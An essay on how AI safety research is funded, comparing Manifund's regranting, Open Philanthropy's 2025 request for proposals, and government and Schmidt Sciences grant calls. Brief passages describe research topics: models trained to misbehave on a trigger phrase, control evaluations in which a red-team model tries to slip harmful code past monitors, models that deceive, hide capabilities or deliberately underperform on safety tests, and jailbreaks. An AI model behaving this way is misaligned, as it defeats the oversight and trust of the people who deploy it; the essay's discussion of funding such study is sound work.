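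Publicity did allow outsiders to object. When the programme was announced, a commenter complained that the partner of its founder, Austin Chen, had a budget of $50,000 despite having little grantmaking experience. Chen replied that she was now his wife and was building the website, and that they both had budgets so they could test the site by making grants themselves. He invited readers to judge her grants, which the site listed.

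After the first year, Manifund rated its small regrantors 8 out of 10 and its large ones 7. The five large regrantors, most of them very well known in the field, had up to $400,000 each, but most were too busy to look for projects. Much of their money was still unspent late in the year, and when several regrantors hurried to use it, they offered more than Manifund had, so it had to turn down two grants it would normally have approved. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who made nine grants, was the exception. The Future Fund had also found that a few regrantors did most of the giving. Manifund's experience suggests that willingness to spend time on grants matters as much as expertise.

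Manifund also let anyone post a proposal on its site for regrantors and the public to fund. It received 150 proposals in 2023 and rated this open call 6 out of 10. Screening the proposals was constant work for a small team, but Chen used the site to choose projects for half of his budget. The open call supplied regrantors with projects, whereas at the Future Fund the open call and regranting had competed for attention.

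Manifund (2025) raised $2.25 million for the 2025 programme and gave each regrantor at least $100,000. Like Karnofsky, it distrusted decisions by committee, and it pointed out that regrantors can offer money to people who haven't asked for it. The money could reach a grantee within a week. Manifund encouraged grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to people in a regrantor's own network, and preferred organisations that had not yet raised $1 million, because Open Philanthropy should already know about larger ones. It also preferred regrantors who weren't professional grantmakers, because professionals could already direct money elsewhere.

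The grants only partly followed this advice. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants worth $2 million for the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, an average of about $14,000, though several regrantors often supported the same project. But about a quarter of the money went to the research organisation Forethought and to Lightcone Infrastructure, neither of which needed discovering. The regrantors who supported Lightcone argued that it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. If so, regranting was useful there because regrantors could disagree with large funders, not because they found people those funders had never heard of.

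Manifund's main evidence for regranting is Timaeus, an interpretability group that received its first funding, $143,000 from four regrantors, in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the new organisation that won Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. *Regranting in 2026* treats the early grant like an investment in a company and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund reports as its entire regranting budget to date. The merger and grant show that the regrantors found a group that a much larger funder later wanted to fund. The calculation is little evidence that the research has made AI safer, and it counts Coefficient's confidence in the merged organisation as a return on the first grant.

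The same essay argues more generally that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because almost everyone knows a few good projects, while a professional who has already funded the obvious ones has to look further. The argument is plausible for small sums, but it also implies that each regrantor's grants will get worse as their budget grows, so a bigger programme needs more regrantors. For 2026 Manifund proposed 10 to 15 people with starting budgets of $100,000 if it raised $2 million, and about 35 people if it raised $5 million. In *Why self-fund your regranting*, it also invited people to become regrantors with their own money, with Manifund handling the legal work of paying individuals and new groups. It particularly had in mind employees of AI companies, many of whom had the expertise and now also had the money.

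Regranting is now only part of what Manifund does. Manifund says it moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects across all its programmes in 2026, as of 1 November, including $2.77 million from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. One of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, has started a call for proposals through his Falcon Fund, which opened in April 2026. The fund takes applications at any time, mostly for $25,000 to $150,000, and decides in about a week. By late September it had given $140,000 to five projects.

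## 2025: Open Philanthropy's $40 million request for proposals

Open Philanthropy had far more money than any regrantor but had trouble spending it in 2024, when it gave $46 million to technical AI safety research. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) rounds this to $50 million and describes the pace of spending as too slow. About $25 million of the $46 million went to benchmarks for AI agents, the subject of the 2023 request for proposals, which left little more than $20 million for interpretability, alignment and everything else the team supported.

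Berger blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior staff and the disappointing results of earlier technical grants. In hindsight, he thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to notice how much improvements in AI models were changing what technical research could achieve. After a search for an experienced outsider failed, Peter Favaloro took over the technical programme from Ajeya Cotra in late 2024 and built up its team.

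A year later Berger wrote that by early 2025 the field was short of money and talent, but no longer short of useful research paradigms. A paradigm here is an accepted way of testing a concern by experiment. For example, researchers can train a language model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input, and check whether standard safety training removes the behaviour. In 2016, when Open Philanthropy was trying to judge MIRI's theorems, language models were too weak for such a test to be very informative.

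If Berger was right, a request for proposals was a sensible response, because a funder can describe the experiments it wants only once researchers have some idea which ones are worth running. His account of 2024 also suggests that Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers. A request for proposals helps with that too, since applicants come to the staff and sort themselves by topic.

### The 21 areas

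According to Coefficient Giving's page for the call, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. It grouped 21 research areas into five clusters, marked eight areas as favourites and warned that three would face a high bar. It asked applicants choosing between areas to avoid those three and ideally pick a favourite.

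| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | High bar | What researchers would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Try to make models break their rules, and find ways to stop it |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 | Study models that deceive people or hide what they can do |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Use a model's internal workings to predict, monitor or change its behaviour |
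| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Develop theories that predict when a model will behave badly |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Clarify the risks of powerful AI, or propose entirely new ways to align it |

A separate guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets out eligibility criteria, optional extras and example projects for the research areas. One favoured area was control evaluations, which test whether people could use an AI system safely even if it were trying to sabotage them. For example, a company might have one model write software and another check it. A "blue team" designs the checks, while a "red team" controls the model that writes the software and tries to slip in a harmful change before the blue team shuts it down. Proposals in this area had to include valuable tasks that gave a malicious model a chance to do harm, a blue team with safeguards, and a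 strong red team. Applicants could choose the tasks and decide what counted as winning.

In some areas the criteria ruled out whole lines of work. Applicants studying jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules) had to look at cases where the model competently pursued a forbidden goal. Projects on models that make things up or misunderstand requests did not qualify, because Open Philanthropy expected those failures to fade as models improved. Applicants working on unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) had to test whether an attacker with full access to the model's parameters could recover that knowledge.

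Some example projects were specific enough for a researcher to start the next day. For instance, the guide suggested checking an earlier finding that training a model against attacks failed to remove hidden flaws and sometimes made them worse.

The boundaries between areas were looser than the criteria within them. The researcher who wanted to test probes would have fallen under monitoring a model's activations, which was not marked as a favourite. But one of the favourites was using knowledge of a model's internals for realistic tasks, and its examples included probing, so she could have proposed almost the same project there. Open Philanthropy gave priority to applications within the 21 areas but also expected to fund some work outside them. Projects had to study large language models or produce insights that would plausibly apply to them.

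### From 300 words to a grant

Open Philanthropy wanted many people to apply. It described the RFP as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding, and encouraged researchers to send the 300-word expression of interest even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. For example, someone could request start-up funding for a university laboratory while still considering a job in industry. Graduate students could apply, and applicants could submit several ideas.

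The staff asked successful applicants to submit a full proposal, preferably within six weeks. The proposal and a short video call would usually be enough for a small grant, but the staff wanted to discuss their main doubts about larger ones. If the staff replied in the planned two weeks and took two more months to decide on the proposal, someone who sent in an idea on the closing date, 15 April, and spent six weeks on the proposal would have had an answer around 10 August. That was much slower than a typical reply from the Long-Term Future Fund, but faster than an S-process round.

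Open Philanthropy closed the call gradually. The form stayed open until 15 July for people the staff had asked to revise and resubmit their ideas. Newcomers could use it too, but they faced a high bar and slower replies because most of the staff had moved on to later stages. Open Philanthropy also dropped a July deadline for full proposals to spread out the work. It kept considering them into August and September, but warned that its standard would rise as staff moved to other projects.

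Grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million. The smallest grants might pay for access to commercial AI models, and the staff expected to approve these more quickly. The largest could give general support to an existing research institute or pay to start a new one. New organisations faced closer checks and a higher standard than other applicants.

Open Philanthropy would pay indirect costs, which universities charge for buildings and administration, only up to 10 per cent of a project's direct costs. This limit mattered particularly to academics because many universities charge much more. If a university waived these charges for donations, Open Philanthropy was willing to consider sending the money through the university's gift office instead.

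### The $157 million and the call's share of it

The technical team gave $157 million in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total, in over 200 grants, so the average grant was under $785,000. Berger credits the call with contributing to the increase but gives no separate figure for the call.

The total also covers grants unrelated to the call, so it could be much larger than the amount the call supplied. The call supplied a little over a third of the $111 million increase if it accounted for only the planned $40 million, and nearly three-quarters if it accounted for twice that. Half of the team's 2024 money had already gone to the subject of an earlier call, so the change in 2025 was also less of a switch from staff-chosen grants to competition than the totals might suggest.

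Even if the call's share were known, it would be unclear how much of the growth the call caused. The team had more staff than before, and its leaders had decided that they were behind and needed to catch up. Open Philanthropy also changed how it approved grants for this call so that the team could move faster, and Berger wrote that other teams were considering something similar. He doesn't describe the change, but elsewhere in the letter he favours giving less senior staff more authority to make decisions and shortening investigations of lower-risk grants. Faster approval would probably have raised spending even without a public call.

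The result helps answer a question Berger raised in March 2025, which was whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risks. A major consideration was whether good projects could absorb the money quickly. More than 200 grants in a year is decent evidence that people were ready to take the money. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the last grants, and most of the projects were too recent to judge by their results.

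### The other routes open that year

Open Philanthropy's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* gives the funder's aims as helping society see what AI can do and what the risks are, developing technical and policy safeguards, and building up the people and institutions the work needs. The request for technical research proposals mainly served the second aim.

Open Philanthropy served the aim of visibility with a separate call for better capability evaluations, which test what AI systems can do. It announced both calls in the same newsletter and set a deadline of 1 April for this one, two weeks before the technical call's. It sought three kinds of work: harder tests of agents' dangerous abilities, better methods for running and interpreting tests, and ways for outsiders to examine companies' models.

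The first part continued the 2023 benchmark call but raised the standard. In 2023 the hardest tasks had to take an expert a few hours, but the staff now thought they would probably need tasks that challenged the world's best experts and took days or more. On its page for the call, Coefficient Giving explains the increase by pointing to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Leading models scored under 2 per cent when it came out, and OpenAI's o3 model had scored 25 per cent by the time the call opened. Open Philanthropy also wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger. Existing tests could sometimes show that a model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, but a high score didn't prove that it was strong enough to.

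The work on outside access was for a different kind of applicant. Independent testers already had limited access to companies' models, and Open Philanthropy's staff expected tighter security to limit it further. They suggested developing cryptographic methods that would let a company prove how its model had performed without sharing the model, but admitted that this would need significant breakthroughs.

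The two calls overlapped, so a researcher studying whether models deliberately do badly on safety tests could have made a case for either. When the evaluation call closed, the staff told people with suitable ideas to use the AI governance call instead, so they could still apply for funding for evaluation work.

The capacity-building programme, launched in 2024, replaced a 2021 call for outreach projects. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund courses, conferences, reading groups, career advice and shared offices. Grants ranged from small sums for individuals to several years of funding for an organisation, and Open Philanthropy expected to make most decisions within eight weeks. The programme did not generally fund research itself, so a university laboratory could get money for a summer school but probably not for its ordinary work. Open Philanthropy asked applicants who also fitted another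 team's call to apply through that call instead.

It makes sense to leave this programme open indefinitely, because a funder that wants more people in a field can benefit from new training programmes at almost any time, whereas a list of research topics can be out of date within a year. The technical call also depended on it, since graduates of MATS and similar programmes, which Open Philanthropy had funded for years, were among the people best prepared to propose work on control evaluations.

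Existing grantees could also receive larger grants without competing against newcomers. Berger described a tension between giving more to these organisations and helping to create new ones, because both need time from the same few grantmakers. In his experience, a new grantee takes far more work per dollar at the start but can achieve more later. This argument became more important when Coefficient turned to recruiting founders in 2026. Some established institutes may have applied for general support through the technical call, so even an internal list might not separate renewals from the call's results.

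### Whether a call can draw people into a field

Open Philanthropy invited applications from researchers who had "barely thought about" the topics. It said many such researchers had switched to safety research in recent years and done valuable work. But they might have switched anyway, as language models became more capable and their risks easier to study.

The best evidence on how calls affect researchers' choices comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Myers studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which normally lets scientists propose any work within its broad mission but also issues calls on particular subjects with money set aside for them. NIH staff told Myers that they used calls to fill gaps in their portfolio. The head of the mental health institute said one purpose was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected", which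 is close to what Open Philanthropy was trying to do.

Myers matched about 140,000 scientists who might have applied to NIH calls in the 2000s with those calls, producing 20.2 million scientist-call pairs. Software scored how similar each call's text was to the scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare terms that appeared in both. Myers then estimated how much this score and the amount of money on offer affected the chance that the scientist would apply, allowing for the number of competitors each scientist could expect.

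Only about 5 in every 10,000 pairs of a scientist and a call led to an application. In one version of the estimate, raising the similarity score by one standard deviation added about 17.5 applications per 10,000 pairs, while raising the money by one standard deviation added about 4. The effect of similarity was concentrated among the scientists who were already closest to the call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

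Myers used these estimates to calculate the cost of changing a scientist's research direction. The abstract of his 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says a shift of one standard deviation takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Such a shift is small. For virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers says, it is about the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and working on a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

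Taken literally, these figures are discouraging for a funder whose technical grants averaged under $785,000 in total. But the price is probably lower in AI. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for a new subject, whereas a computer scientist who moves from making language models more accurate to making them harder to jailbreak can use the same computers and much of the same code. On the other hand, Open Philanthropy had to compete with AI companies for people, a problem the NIH mostly didn't have. Berger noted that some people he wanted to hire as grantmakers could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at those companies, and the same is presumably true of some researchers.

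The study has other limits. If the NIH chose subjects that scientists disliked for reasons unrelated to their past work, Myers would have overestimated the cost of changing direction. Members of Congress also press the NIH to issue calls on particular diseases, often ones where research looks promising, which could make his estimate too low. Myers also assumed that scientists knew about every call and could predict their competition reasonably well.

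His results on applicant quality are more favourable to calls. In 2018 he concluded that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked quite similar. In the published version he thought the extra cost of calls might be more than offset, because more productive scientists applied to them. This supports using calls to attract strong applicants, but does not show that they attract new ones. Among the applications he compared, "new investigators", the NIH's term for people without an earlier major grant, submitted 20 per cent of those answering calls and 26 per cent of those in open competitions.

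The 2025 call most likely brought in machine learning researchers who were already close to the listed topics. There were many of them because jailbreaks, unlearning and interpretability had become ordinary subjects at machine learning conferences. A call in 2016 would have reached far fewer such people, which helps explain why the Future of Life Institute's competition attracted so little work on deep learning. Coefficient could test the claim about newcomers by publishing two numbers missing from Berger's letter: how many grantees had never worked on safety before, and how many were still working on it two years later.

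If changing direction is expensive for established scientists, it may be cheaper to reach people before they specialise. This supports the capacity-building programme only indirectly, because Myers studied scientists who already had publications, not students choosing a first subject.

### Objections to the list of topics

Open Philanthropy had admitted the list's main weakness, that its topics were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and expected its priorities to change. The staff knew these areas partly because they had already funded people working on them, so a request for proposals written this way can reinforce a funder's earlier choices. A researcher with an important idea that no evaluator had considered could still apply, but had to persuade people who had announced other priorities.

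However, familiarity with the topics lets grantmakers judge proposals quickly. A grantmaker who knows the literature on hidden flaws in models can tell from 300 words whether an idea is new, and the staff could not have replied in two weeks if they had had to learn each subject first. The alternative was probably an open application, since nobody had a neutral list of the best topics in the field. The same evaluators would then have had the same preferences without publishing them, as they did in the 2025 call.

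The amount of detail is also a worry, because Berger himself warned against a "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. A guide that specifies what an attacker must have access to and which failures count moves somewhat toward that trap. Open Philanthropy partly guarded against it by accepting work from outside the list and by offering general support, which lets an institute drop a listed topic when a better one comes up. How much this helped depends on how many such grants it made, which the team's total doesn't show.

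The high bar for conceptual work is harder to defend by the call's own reasoning. Two of the three areas with a high bar were conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Yet the staff wrote that they were far from confident that any existing technique would still work on such systems, and that the remaining obstacles were unlikely to be straightforward engineering problems. Someone who agreed might expect the call to favour new ideas.

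The staff's eight favourites included some theory, such as a method for estimating how often a model will do something terrible when the event is too rare to appear in testing. Someone can check the result of that work against a real model. Conceptual research usually has no such result, and the call described reasoning about these risks as extremely challenging. Even a long investigation had not let Open Philanthropy judge MIRI's research with confidence, and it could not investigate hundreds of short applications in that way. With a low bar, it would have funded a lot of work without being able to tell the good from the bad.

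But this defence is about the evaluators' limits, and is no reason to think conceptual research is less valuable. Good conceptual researchers who have no reputation yet lose out. Established researchers had other options in 2025. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders supported John Wentworth's theoretical research, and Open Philanthropy itself supported some big-picture work at research organisations.

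During the year, Open Philanthropy also became less able to judge such work, as Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith left after years of thinking about how advanced AI might go wrong. Berger was glad that organisations such as Forethought and METR could now employ people like them, but he saw a growing need for researchers inside Coefficient who could turn big-picture ideas into plans for grants. In 2026 he listed rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority.

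## 2023 to 2026: Calls run by governments and by Schmidt Sciences

Open Philanthropy changed the deadlines of its 2025 call while the call was open. Government funders have less freedom to do this because they have to treat applicants alike and account for what the money bought. The government schemes described here are all competitions for projects. Schmidt Sciences works in much the same way, although as a private funder it could give money however it likes.

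| Scheme | Opened | Planned total | Size of grant | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | February 2023 | $20M | Up to $1.5M | 11 in the first round |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | Autumn 2024 | No figure | Up to £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | March 2025 | £5M | £50,000 to £200,000 | No figure |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | July 2025 | £15M, later £27M | £50,000 to £1M | 60 |
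| Science of Trustworthy AI (Schmidt Sciences) | Early 2026 | No figure | Up to $5M or more | None listed by late October 2026 |

### A foundation pays into a government call

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, opened a call for proposals on the safety of "learning-enabled systems", meaning systems with machine learning components, such as self-driving cars. The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two rounds, and Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million to pass on to researchers through the programme.

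In 2023, Open Philanthropy helped fund a National Science Foundation competition without any say in which proposals won. In 2015, it had added money to the Future of Life Institute's competition only after its staff had read the applications. Under the terms of the National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency ran the peer review and picked the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe the reviewing and read the proposals, the panel summaries, and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

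In return, Open Philanthropy got a lot of expert reviewing. An NSF programme officer reads each proposal, usually with three to ten outside specialists, and every applicant receives the reviews and an explanation of the decision. Open Philanthropy had only one person working mainly on technical AI safety for much of 2023 and could not have organised anything similar. Access to this review process may have been part of the programme's appeal, although Open Philanthropy's grant page mentions only the programme's purpose.

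The NSF set strict rules for proposals, which could run to 15 pages and had to contain four sections with set headings, including a safety plan and a plan to validate the results. It returned proposals that lacked these sections without reading them. Researchers could take part in only one proposal per deadline, and the agency promised to make no exceptions "to treat everyone fairly and consistently". It hoped to tell applicants the outcome within six months.

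The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 university-led projects, about $1 million each, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. Most were about robots, vehicles, power grids or other physical systems. Researchers at Princeton, for example, planned a monitor that would step in when a robot was about to do something dangerous. Only two projects, at Harvard and UCLA, were clearly about AI that generates text or other content.

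The NSF had also ruled out research on protecting systems against attackers. Two years later, in its own call, Open Philanthropy chose four of its eight favourite areas from the group of topics on attacking and defending models. Working through the NSF gave Open Philanthropy access to engineers it might never have met, but much of the money went to subjects fairly different from those its own staff would soon ask for.

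### Rules that tie the money to a project

The UK government's definition of a challenge fund favours project funding. The Cabinet Office defines it as "a competitive process under a grant scheme" that pays for a range of projects on criteria published in advance. The Civil Aviation Authority (2025) quotes this definition in guidance for a small fund of its own.

Applications to the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's largest scheme, must meet five criteria. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a proposal must be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and its team and budget must be likely to deliver. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, one enthusiastic recommender is enough. Karnofsky's ideal grant, a strange idea that will probably fail, could meet the institute's innovation criterion but not its feasibility criterion, for which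 assessors look for defined objectives, a realistic plan and expected outcomes.

The institute also answered applicants' questions in a public document, with project details removed, and refused to answer emails individually, so that no applicant got private help that others lacked. Shortlisted applicants worked with a "Research Sponsor", an institute expert who helped them improve their proposals but could not sit on the panel that judged them. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says this rule was meant to avoid "advocacy bias". In active grantmaking, by contrast, the person who designs a project is often its main advocate inside the funder.

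The rules on costs are the most restrictive. Grantees may spend the money on materials, software, computing and travel, and on salaries for people who work directly on the project if a full audit trail supports their hours. They may charge for rent or administration only as far as these help the project. The institute won't pay for lobbying, for equipment meant to outlast the project, or for training, because it expects teams to have the necessary skills. ARIA, another British public funder, asks applicants for a cost breakdown based on its list of eligible costs, and a more detailed one before signing. The NSF's conditions also cover the origin of the iron and steel that a project uses.

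The AI Security Institute pays Challenge Fund grantees after they do the work. When the fund opened, the institute planned to pay on completion, but three months later, after feedback from applicants, it switched to monthly payments in arrears (AI Security Institute, *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*). Under the original plan, a small nonprofit that won £120,000 for six months and spent £20,000 a month would have had to find the whole £120,000 first. With monthly payments, it would need £20,000, plus whatever it spent while waiting for each claim to go through. The Alignment Project also pays monthly in arrears, with a single payment in advance only in exceptional cases.

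The institute recommended that Alignment Project grants last between 6 and 24 months. If a team cannot finish, the funders may stop paying and ask for some of the money back. If a researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. Researchers on these grants have a list of promised deliverables and monthly calls with a sponsor, whereas a Howard Hughes investigator who lost interest in a project could start another.

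None of the five schemes offers general support. At a webinar in August 2025, the institute said the Alignment Project's money was a grant with conditions about milestones, deliverables and monitoring, not an unrestricted gift. Companies may come closest to an exception, because some of the project's backers are venture capital investors who take shares in return, and a company can normally spend an investor's money on any part of its business.

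A lab can therefore use these schemes to add a project, but it needs other money to keep its staff between projects or train them in a new subject. The government schemes depend on other funders having already paid for this. A team that Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported for years can much more easily show a track record, wait for payment in arrears and start work within two weeks of signing.

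### Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund

The institute made its first grants under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute. It announced the scheme at the AI summit in Seoul to fund work on "systemic" safety, which most AI safety funders had not addressed. Systemic safety means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI, rather than making the AI models themselves safer. Applicants could study how hospitals, schools, courts, the media or the economy might be vulnerable to advanced AI over the next two to five years, collect data on these vulnerabilities, or test a remedy.

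The AI Safety Institute said in *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) that it wanted to "crowdsource ideas" about which risks mattered and to fund groups it had "little awareness of or so far underestimated". It deliberately kept the scope broad, and one of its tests of success was whether the first grants identified good subjects for larger ones. Open Philanthropy had given much the same reason for supporting an open competition in 2015.

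Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, administered the competition. Reviewers from outside the funders and the institute assessed every application, an expert panel considered the shortlist, and the institute then chose 20 projects. Each project needed a leader in the UK, who could pass up to 30 per cent of the money to partners abroad. Each received no more than £200,000, so the 20 projects cost at most £4 million in total.

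The institute also reserved the right to use "partial randomisation" when drawing up the shortlist, which usually means a lottery among proposals that reviewers can't confidently separate. A lottery could have spared the Future Fund's staff much of their debate over borderline applications in 2022. It would also allow an unusually fair test of the scheme. Since only luck would separate the borderline winners from the borderline losers, the institute could follow both groups for a few years and see what difference the chance of a grant had made. Nobody in AI safety funding seems to have tried this.

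The Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025, was closer to the institute's own work. In Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, described the problems as resistance to misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems, alignment and society's resilience to new threats. The minister, Feryal Clark, stressed economic growth and faster adoption of AI, aims that a government funder also has to serve. The earlier scheme's guidance had included a question about how the grants would benefit the UK.

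This time universities and nonprofits in any country could apply. According to *Grants*, the AI Security Institute would decide on an expression of interest within two to four weeks, help a shortlisted applicant improve the proposal for about two weeks, and decide on the full application within another four weeks. A shortlisted applicant would therefore have an answer in eight to ten weeks, roughly as fast as Open Philanthropy's 2025 call at its quickest. The institute timed each application from its arrival, so applicants did not have to wait for a round to close.

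Applicants also had to propose research that would not happen without the money. This condition makes sense because taxpayers gain little by paying for work that a philanthropist would have funded anyway, but it is hard to check. A researcher at a lab with general support could have asked her director for the money instead, so her project might fail the condition for reasons unrelated to its quality.

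The fund received more than a hundred applications in its first three months. Many people found the budgeting rules confusing, and the institute published clearer guidance on costs. At the maximum grant size, £5 million would have paid for 25 projects.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, with a deadline six weeks later. The project attracted far more interest than the Challenge Fund because of its larger grants and probably its better-known backers. The institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

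Applicants had to look for ways either to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, for example by having another system check its actions, or to build systems that don't try in the first place. The institute listed priority areas for both problems but accepted other relevant ideas, including work on policy, and invited researchers from fields that had never considered them.

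The expression of interest allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. The total of 1,200 words was four times what Open Philanthropy had asked for earlier in the year. The institute planned to send results one week after the deadline, which for 800 applications meant judging about 160 every working day.

The institute shortlisted 101 teams, about one in eight, and eventually funded 60 of them. Most of the selection was therefore based on 1,200 words. The roughly 700 teams it rejected at this stage got no individual feedback, while the shortlisted teams had about a month to improve their plans and budgets with a Research Sponsor. Such help is valuable to good researchers who explain their work badly, but it came only after the stage where bad writing hurts applicants most.

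Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full proposals. The institute had planned to announce decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, as the AI Impact Summit in India was ending, according to a press release reprinted by Granted AI. Successful applicants may have heard privately before then. The winners came from eight of the 42 countries.

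If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000. The institute picked out three as examples:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, so that people can follow its reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including what a system should remember and what it should forget.
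- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a more predictable method of training AI models.

The last two are examples of people from outside the usual circles, and they suggest how a call can reach such people cheaply. Myers estimated that it takes a lot of money to change a biomedical scientist's research direction. But Silverstein had already helped develop the training method, and Bergemann and Morris were applying their existing tools to a new problem. They didn't have to change direction much, because the institute had described the problem broadly enough for their own work to fit.

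In February the AI Security Institute promised a second round for the summer, and in March it still gave that date on its web page *Our priority research areas*. By August it had changed its plans. The institute now states on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant schemes. The page gives no reason.

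The change matters most to the rejected applicants, because the institute had told them they could revise their proposals and resubmit in a later round. Professors can wait for that round while their universities pay their salaries, but people who had hoped to leave a job for alignment research did not know when they could reapply.

### Pooled money, and companies that pay for the call

The Alignment Project began with over £15 million and reached £27 million after six more backers joined in February 2026. Its 16 backers include government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and several investors. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

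Applicants fill in one form for all the sponsors. The institute checks eligibility, runs the reviews and assigns the sponsors, so sponsors without their own alignment experts can use the institute's. Pooling also lets projects run for longer. The institute recommended 6 to 24 months for the scheme as a whole but 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly, and six months is barely long enough to hire a postdoctoral researcher. It didn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that government budgets run by financial year and foundation budgets don't have to.

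Under this arrangement, each backer may score applications by its own criteria, and the rules on publishing results can depend on whose money a project receives. Applicants who asked about this were told that the institute would decide case by case, so they could spend a month on a full proposal before knowing what conditions would apply.

A more serious worry is that the institute tests the models of the companies that pay for its grants. Alignment research may also produce results that embarrass those companies, for example by showing that a safeguard in a popular model doesn't work, and they might prefer to fund research that improves their products. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the project's expert advisers, was on OpenAI's board when Schmidt Sciences gave him a grant in 2025. Bengio is also an adviser, according to the AI Security Institute, and his nonprofit won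 an award. The institute says that the advisers guide the research focus, that it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and that a panel independent of the sponsors judges the full proposals.

A scheme like this would be hard to run without some such connections, since the field is small and the people who understand it best work in it. The companies also brought in money that the government hadn't offered, and it seems fair that businesses profiting from AI should help pay to make it safe. The main issue is how much influence they get in return. The NSF's donors could only observe, but the Alignment Project's backers may apply their own criteria. Nothing in the published guidance prevents a company from using those criteria to avoid an awkward project, though the guidance doesn't show that any company has done so. A list matching each award to the backer who paid for it would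 help outsiders check.

Company money can also reach researchers with much less government involvement. The AI Safety Fund got its money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn. The independent Meridian Institute ran it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over (the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The Forum decided to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. The Alignment Project, by contrast, puts a public body with its own experts between the companies and the researchers they support.

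### Schmidt Sciences chooses calls

Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded in 2024, has funded AI safety mainly through calls, although it also pays into the Alignment Project and helped pay for the AI Safety Fund. Because it isn't accountable to taxpayers, it could instead find grantees through its contacts, as Open Philanthropy did for years, or give labs general support.

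When Schmidt Sciences announced its first 27 projects, worth $10 million together, it argued that academics had expertise that was going unused because they lacked AI companies' computing power and access to models (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025)). So along with the money, it offered computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. It also planned to bring the winners together in California to build a community of researchers. A call suits those aims because a funder can't build a wide academic community out of people it already knows. One winner was Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of a sceptical book called *AI Snake Oil*, who might not have appeared on a list drawn from the AI safety community's own contacts.

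The average first-round grant was about $370,000. Some awards in the next round were a similar size. For example, Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study whether language models reason towards conclusions that suit them (Tech Policy Lab, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026).

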